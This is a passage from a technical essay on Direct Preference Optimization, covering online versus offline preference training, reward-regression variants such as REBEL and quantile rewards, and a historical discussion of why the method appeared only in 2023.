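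In practice, they found that online training worked better. They trained models from the Pythia family to summarize Reddit posts and used the DPO loss for both approaches, so that the optimizer could not explain the result. The offline version trained on the human comparisons. The online version first fitted a reward model to those comparisons, then sampled 25 summaries per prompt and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a new pair. Online training had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they used less data. A round of online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without new human labels.

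They tested several explanations for the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that extra samples make optimization easier. The penalty could not explain the gap either, because both versions used the same one. The explanation they did not rule out is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. If so, a simple reward model can be learned from limited data, and reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rewards.

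The token-level form of the optimum makes this plausible. A reward model scores a finished text, while DPO's log-ratio reward is a sum over tokens. At the optimum, each term equals the change in soft value that its token causes, so the policy has to predict how every partial text will turn out to get these terms right. In line with this, reward models that scored whole summaries predicted held-out preferences better than models that summed token scores, and adding DPO's reference policy reduced accuracy further.

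The explanation also predicts that the gap should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. For two-word summaries, online training gained only about one point. It gained nothing when the reward was the overlap with a particular human-written summary, a score that is hard to learn without knowing that summary. These are good tests, but they cover one kind of task and one family of models, and shortening a summary to two words changes more than the difficulty of writing it. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

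### Explicit rewards

The inverted formula is also useful when rewards are numeric, for example from a reward model or a program that checks answers. One can then fit the log-ratio to the reward by least squares. With only one response per prompt, however, the $\beta \log Z(x)$ term does not cancel.

REBEL, the method of Gao and colleagues, keeps the pairs. It samples two responses $y$ and $y'$ to each prompt and fits the difference between their rewards:

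$$\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)} - \big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big]\right)^2.$$

REBEL learns how much better one response is than the other, not just which one won, as in DPO. Its reference $\pi_t$ is the policy from the previous round, as in relative entropy policy search. An exact fit gives $\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t \exp(r/\beta)$. Gao and colleagues also proved that an approximate fit, using one Gauss–Newton step for least squares, gives Kakade's natural gradient. When a 6.9-billion-parameter model was trained to summarize Reddit posts, REBEL outperformed both PPO and DPO.

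Another option is to estimate the partition function. The developers of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model released in 2025, estimated $\log Z(x)$ from the rewards of several responses sampled for the same prompt. The natural estimate is

$$\beta \log Z(x) \approx \beta \log\left(\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \exp\big(r(x,y_i)/\beta\big)\right),$$

where the $k$ responses come from the reference policy. It tends to be too low, especially when $\beta$ is small and good responses are rare. In the three-response example with $\beta = 0.25$, the true value is 1.605. Four samples miss the best response 41% of the time, and the estimate is then at most 1.

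A cruder substitute is the average reward, which is close to $\beta \log Z(x)$ only when $\beta$ is large. At $\beta = 1$ the average is 0.7, while the correct value is 1.027. Subtracting too little produces targets whose implied probabilities add up to 1.39, so no real policy can match them all. The least-squares fit over samples from the reference gives the three responses probabilities of about 0.23, 0.32 and 0.45, compared with 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 at the true optimum. The error therefore acts like a stronger KL penalty. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) studies this kind of effect in language-model training.

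Some earlier RLHF work used a similar shortcut, subtracting the reward of a human-written response from the reward of the model's response. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as a single-sample estimate of the normalizing term. In PPO, the term doesn't change the optimal policy, but leaving it out can make the gradient much noisier.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) changes the reward so that the partition function has a known value. $Z(x)$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ under the reference, so it depends only on how the rewards of the reference policy's responses are distributed. The method replaces each reward with its quantile $q$, the share of those responses that score no higher. If there are no ties, quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, and

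$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{q/\beta}\, dq = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right).$$

Because $Z$ is known, the regression needs only one response per prompt. Estimating the quantile still requires scoring a sample of the reference policy's responses. The new reward also discards information, since a prompt whose responses are all nearly equal in quality gets the same spread of quantiles as one whose responses range from useless to excellent. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference is 1.3 nats in both cases. When rewards are only 0 or 1, as is common in mathematics and coding, many responses tie and the simple formula for $Z$ no longer holds.

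## Why the combination appeared only in 2023

The Stanford group recorded fairly well how they arrived at DPO. It is harder to say why nobody developed it sooner, because researchers rarely write down the steps they did not take. Most explanations of the delay are therefore inferences, and several plausible ones fit poorly with the dates and author lists.

### How late it was

Rafailov and colleagues posted the DPO paper on 29 May 2023. The length of the delay depends on the starting date, and choosing one means assuming something about what was missing.

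| Starting point | Delay to May 2023 | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted regression, June 2007 | 15 years 11 months | the exponential form was enough |
| Relative entropy policy search (REPS), July 2010 | 12 years 10 months | an explicit KL bound and a logarithmic form of the solution were enough |
| Sequence Tutor, November 2016 | 6 years 6 months | a KL penalty toward a pretrained sequence model was enough |
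| Ziegler and colleagues, September 2019 | 3 years 8 months | comparisons, the penalty and the formula had to be in one place |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | 6 months | many people had to want a simpler method |

2007 is hard to defend as the start of the delay before DPO. Peters and Schaal used the exponential form as a step in another method, and their paper has no explicit KL penalty. If having the mathematics were enough, the delay could just as well start in 1952, when Bradley and Terry published their model of comparisons and Gibbs's theorem was already 50 years old. The delay would then be about 70 years.

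2019 is the fairest starting point for the idea itself. The paper by Ziegler and colleagues has human comparisons, a fixed reference model, the KL penalty and the formula for the optimum, all applied to text, so a careful reader had everything needed for DPO. Mischa Panchenko also counts from 2019 in *RLHF without RL* (2024), a post for the blog track of the ICLR machine learning conference. Panchenko asks why such a short derivation took almost four years to appear, and offers only a guess.

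Counting from ChatGPT measures how quickly someone found the shortcut once people outside a few companies needed it. By that measure DPO was fast.

### The group's own account

According to the contribution statement at the end of the DPO paper, Archit Sharma started the discussion of weighted regression as an alternative to PPO and wrote the first analysis connecting it with DPO. Rafael Rafailov proposed autoregressive reward models in discussions with Eric Mitchell and derived the DPO objective. Mitchell wrote the first implementation and ran the first experiments.

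The statement does not define "autoregressive reward model", but the term presumably means a model that scores a text token by token, the way a language model assigns probabilities. DPO's log-ratio reward has this form.

The two proposals would have simplified different stages of RLHF. Weighted regression could replace PPO in the last stage, but it would still need a reward for every sample. An autoregressive reward model would give the reward model from the previous stage the same structure as the policy. With the inverted formula, one model serves as both the policy and the reward model. This reconstruction is an inference, since the statement doesn't give the dates or order of the discussions.

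The podcast Latent Space recorded the group's talk at NeurIPS in December 2023 and interviewed Sharma at their poster. In the talk, Mitchell said that they had set out to simplify RLHF because PPO had so many moving parts. Sharma said that they had been looking at the equation when Rafailov did some algebra, and they realized that they might "completely skip the RL part". As a general motive, Sharma added that when a procedure learns three things in sequence, removing one of them is a large gain.

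Chelsea Finn, whose lab they worked in, urged them to hurry because someone else might publish the idea or it might lose its relevance. By Sharma's account, they put the paper together in the three weeks before the mid-May NeurIPS deadline. That puts most of the work in late April and early May 2023.

These are recollections from about seven months later, but they fit the contribution statement. The group's 2024 guest lecture at Stanford apparently gave the same motive. According to an automatic summary of the lecture, Recall's *Stanford CS234 I Guest Lecture on DPO* (2024), DPO arose from the difficulty of getting PPO to work on particular research problems. None of these accounts mentions inverse reinforcement learning, the field that had solved similar formulas for the reward.

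### What the paper cites

Rafailov and colleagues cite four papers for the closed-form optimum: Peters and Schaal (2007), Peng and colleagues (2019), Korbak and colleagues (2022) on distribution matching, and Go and colleagues (2023) on other divergences. The first two are about weighted regression, which matches Sharma's part in the contribution statement. The last two treat the optimum as a target distribution for a language model, and Rafailov and colleagues cite them again for the claim that estimating $Z(x)$ takes a lot of computation.

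"Direct Preference Optimization" also cites Ziegler and colleagues, but for the RLHF procedure and not for the optimum. Their formula for the optimum may have been overlooked, since they don't derive it and use it only as a benchmark.

The references omit REPS, the closest early match. Panchenko links the formula to REPS and calls it well known in reinforcement learning. Korbak, Perez and Buckley's paper on the Bayesian interpretation is also missing, but we can infer little from that because the references include another Korbak paper that contains the same optimum. They also include Sergey Levine's 2018 tutorial on control as inference, the framework from which the Bayesian argument starts.

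A missing citation doesn't show that the authors had not read a paper. The list also omits a 2016 paper on adversarial networks and inverse reinforcement learning, even though its first author, Finn, also co-wrote Direct Preference Optimization. The discriminator in the 2016 paper contains the inverted formula for a uniform reference.

### The formula as a target

One explanation is that people who knew the formula saw it as a target distribution to approximate, so they treated the partition function $Z$ as the problem to solve. The published record fits this well. Peng and colleagues fitted a network to the target, and Korbak and colleagues worked on estimating $Z$. Even the DPO paper first presents the formula as hard to use in practice because of the partition function, then rearranges it.

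Other researchers had rearranged the formula before 2023. The solution in REPS has a logarithmic version, path consistency learning uses the log-ratio in an equation for the reward, and IQ-Learn recovers a reward from a Q-function. The formula itself therefore didn't prevent anyone from solving for the reward. The researchers who solved for it had demonstrations or known rewards, while the groups who knew the formula from language-model work mostly wanted to sample from the target distribution.

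This explanation is also hard to test, because a paper that never inverts the formula would read the same whether the researchers had not thought of doing so or had no use for the result.

### Numerical rewards

In most reinforcement learning problems, the environment supplies a numerical reward for each action. There is little reason to write a known reward in terms of an unknown policy. And when there is only one action per state, $Z(x)$ does not cancel, because there is no second reward to subtract.

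This accounts for much of the period before 2017. Numerical rewards made the step unnecessary for most purposes, but it was still possible, because the cancellation works for them too. Subtracting the rewards of two responses to the same prompt removes $\beta \log Z(x)$, and REBEL used the formula this way in 2024.

Comparisons were also available earlier than this explanation suggests. Rafailov and colleagues cite work on learning from preferences that goes back to 2012. In a contextual dueling bandit, for example, the learner sees only which of two actions won, and looks for a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other policy. This problem has no reward or reference policy, so there is no formula to invert. Preference-based reinforcement learning assumes a hidden reward, but its methods generally estimated that reward first and then optimized it. Christiano and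 colleagues did this in 2017 with comparisons of short clips of behavior, without a penalty for leaving a fixed reference policy.

Comparisons and a fixed reference therefore first came together in Ziegler and colleagues' paper. After that, numerical rewards can explain the delay only for people who worked on other problems, including some who worked on language models. In 2022, Quark and ILQL were both attempts to replace PPO for text, and both started from rewards that someone had already supplied or computed. So researchers were looking for simpler methods before DPO, but mostly for simpler ways to use a given reward.

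### Robots and whole texts

Robotics researchers had the formula first, but their usual setting differs from text generation. Their reference is normally the previous policy, and the result of an action is partly random.

The algebra works for any $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, including a moving one, but a moving reference makes the result less attractive. Each comparison gives information about the log-ratio to one particular reference, and in robotics that reference is out of date after the next update.

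States and transitions cause more trouble. Hejna and Sadigh found with Inverse Preference Learning that two recorded trajectories may start and end in different states, so their value terms don't cancel. The problem remained after DPO. According to Recall, the DPO group said in their lecture that the method fails for control problems under the usual assumption about preferences and needs one based on regret.

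The usual assumption is that people prefer the movement with the higher total reward. Under the regret assumption they prefer the one with the better decisions, meaning the higher total advantage. Suppose one robot starts next to its goal and dawdles, while another starts far away and takes the best route but runs out of time. The first may collect more reward, but the second has less regret. For the KL-penalized optimum, an action's advantage, $Q(x,y) - V(x)$, equals its log-ratio reward, so the probability of preferring movement 1 to movement 2 is

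$$\sigma\!\left(\beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi^*(y^1_t \mid x^1_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^1_t \mid x^1_t)} - \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi^*(y^2_t \mid x^2_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^2_t \mid x^2_t)}\right),$$

where the superscripts number the movements. No value terms remain, wherever the movements start or end, and random transitions do no harm because $Q$ already averages over them. Contrastive Preference Learning, a method from later in 2023 on which Hejna and Rafailov worked together, uses this idea to extend DPO to sequences of decisions.

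These differences in setting explain why a typical robotics project would not have led to DPO, so it makes sense that DPO appeared first for text, but they don't exclude robotics as a whole. In the contextual version of REPS, which was in a survey by 2013, a robot picks one complete movement for each context, and everything cancels there too. Robotics researchers also collected human judgments. For example, Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee taught a robot to hand objects to people from human feedback, and Rafailov and colleagues list that work among the methods that estimate a hidden score and then optimize it.

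A related suggestion is that DPO needs the exact probability of a whole output, which became routine only with language models. This one fails on the dates. Sequence Tutor had exact probabilities for whole melodies in 2016, and translation models had them for sentences. Robot policies often had them too. In the ratio of two policies' probabilities for the same path, the environment's own probabilities cancel, which leaves

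$$\log \frac{\pi(\text{path})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{path})} = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x_t)}.$$

If each policy is a normal distribution over actions, every term is easy to compute.

### Working pipelines

Panchenko guesses that researchers put too much effort into following a working solution when they should have looked for a simpler one. He compares this to the region-beta paradox, in which a mild problem lasts longer than a severe one because people act only on the severe one. For example, someone who walks to nearby places and cycles to distant ones may reach a shop two miles away sooner than a shop one mile away.

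If this is right, the shortcut should have come from people for whom PPO was not working. It came from a Stanford group that found PPO hard to use and wanted to avoid it. The laboratories with working PPO pipelines published no such shortcut.

Their behavior after May 2023 suggests that they also had reasons to keep a separate reward model. In December 2023, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?* that, judging by many conversations, the leading laboratories clearly trained reward models separately from policies. Among the possible advantages he gave, a reward model can learn from kinds of preference data for which nobody has derived a DPO-style loss, and reinforcement learning can use scores that involve no comparisons, such as whether a program runs correctly.

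Sharma passed on a similar reaction from John Schulman of OpenAI, the lead author of PPO. Schulman had tried DPO and said that it worked, but there were questions about rewards trained on more than pairwise preferences. Sharma speculated that a laboratory might also give the reward model information that the policy doesn't have. For example, if a grader sees the correct answer $z$ to a mathematics problem, the reward is $r(x,y,z)$. The policy has to respond without seeing $z$, so its log-ratio cannot represent that reward.

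In April 2024, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* reported that ChatGPT and Claude used reward models and methods such as PPO, while methods such as DPO often had the best results on academic benchmarks. But according to Recall, the DPO group told students that Mistral had used only DPO for this stage of training and that Meta's Llama 3 combined DPO with other methods.

This explanation best fits the years from 2019 to 2022, when the people who knew RLHF best were at companies where PPO worked. Its weakness is that a simpler method would have saved those companies work too, at least for quick experiments. Ziegler and colleagues had complained about the complexity of their own software.

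### Data, models and demand

In 2022 and 2023, many more people gained the ability and a reason to train models on preferences. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that DPO came out while many groups were struggling to build open versions of the RLHF pipeline. Most open models described as aligned had undergone only supervised fine-tuning.

A group with modest resources could have run the DPO paper's sentiment experiment in late 2019. The experiment used GPT-2-large, the same size of model that Ziegler and colleagues had trained, with movie reviews from a dataset published in 2011, and it needed no human labels.

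The summarization test used GPT-J, a model from 2021, and comparisons that OpenAI researchers had collected for their 2020 paper. Only the dialogue test needed newer material, which was 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic (2022) and the Pythia model (2023). The group also used recent open software for PPO baselines and GPT-4 as a judge, but only to evaluate DPO, not to train models with it.

So a lack of data or models cannot explain why nobody had the idea or tested it on a small scale, though it may explain why few people would have noticed if someone had. Panchenko thought the small original experiments were "not very convincing", and that the convincing evidence came from larger models trained by others. The most important were Zephyr, with 7 billion parameters, and Tülu 2, with 70 billion. Lambert recalls that people did not find data and settings that worked well with DPO until about autumn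 2023.

DPO's results depended heavily on the training settings. Interconnects mentions learning rates as low as $5 \times 10^{-7}$ in successful runs. Nvidia's comparison, which slightly favored PPO, used $9 \times 10^{-6}$, 18 times as high. The developers of another open model, Starling, saw no significant improvement from DPO in a preliminary test, possibly because their starting model had already had a form of preference training. Someone who tried the same loss in 2020 with ordinary settings might have seen poor results and given up on it, though there is no record of such an attempt.

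### Separate communities

Another explanation is that the pieces were spread across groups of researchers who did not read one another's papers. Roboticists had the formula, inverse reinforcement learning researchers had inverted it to write the reward in terms of the policy, and language-model researchers had the preference comparisons. The citations partly fit this explanation. The DPO paper cites work on weighted regression and distribution matching, but none of the inverse reinforcement learning papers that had written rewards in terms of policies.

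The author lists are strong evidence that the pieces were not confined to separate groups of researchers. Paul Christiano co-wrote both the 2016 paper whose discriminator contains the inverted formula and the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues, which includes both preference comparisons and the closed-form optimum. Sergey Levine also co-wrote the 2016 paper, followed by papers on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning in 2017, advantage-weighted regression in 2019 and ILQL for language models in 2022. Chelsea Finn, another co-author of the 2016 paper, supervised the work on DPO six and a half years later.

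These researchers already knew the other field's literature, having written parts of it, but knowing the two results did not mean they would connect them. In the 2016 paper, the data were demonstrations, and the discriminator learned the normalizer as a constant. Nothing in that setup would have suggested that comparing two outputs cancels the constant.

A weaker version of the explanation may still hold. The DPO group combined a robot-learning lab with language-model researchers, and its members were interested in weighted regression and had recently become frustrated with PPO. Few groups had all of that before 2023. However, this explanation relies on hindsight, and one could just as easily find special circumstances for any other group that had made the discovery.

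### The case that it was not late

DPO may have appeared about as soon as the problem mattered to many researchers. Before ChatGPT, few people outside a handful of companies trained language models on human comparisons, so few had any use for a simpler method.

If so, several groups should have reached similar ideas at about the same time, and to some extent they did. Hejna and Sadigh posted Inverse Preference Learning five days before DPO. SLiC-HF also came out before DPO but did not catch on, according to Lambert. Finn's warning that someone else might publish first suggests the idea already seemed within reach of others.

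Calendar time can also be a poor measure of effort when a field grows quickly. If, for illustration, 20 people had worked on the problem for the three years before ChatGPT's release and 500 for the six months after it, the first group would have put in 60 person-years and the second 250. Most of the chances to find the shortcut would then have come in the six months after the release, even if a person-year of work was equally likely to produce it in either period.

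The near-simultaneous work only partly supports this view. These methods shared DPO's aim of training on comparisons without the usual reward model and PPO, but none used the log-ratio to make the policy its own reward model. SLiC-HF does not use the closed-form optimum. Inverse Preference Learning comes much closer to DPO, but it also came from Stanford, so it is not evidence that distant groups were arriving at the same algebra.

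The argument is also weaker for the companies. RLHF mattered to OpenAI from 2019 and was central to InstructGPT by early 2022. OpenAI's researchers had the strongest reason to simplify the method, and the formula was in their own paper, so three years and eight months was a real delay for them. PPO working well enough explains that delay better than a lack of interest does.

### Whether a laboratory had it privately

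A company could have found the same loss earlier and kept it secret. In *RLHF progress*, published on Interconnects in November 2023, Lambert wrote that people at the leading laboratories generally did not share even the few things they understood about RLHF.

But no known paper, patent, talk or interview describes a private version of DPO that predates the Stanford group's work. Sharma's account of Schulman's reaction is weak evidence against one, because it describes someone at OpenAI trying a method that was new to him. It is a secondhand remark about one person, though, so it isn't evidence about other teams or companies.

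The laboratories' continued use of reward models does not settle the question either. A company would have kept its existing pipeline in 2023 if it had never thought of DPO, or if it had tried DPO privately and found that PPO worked better.
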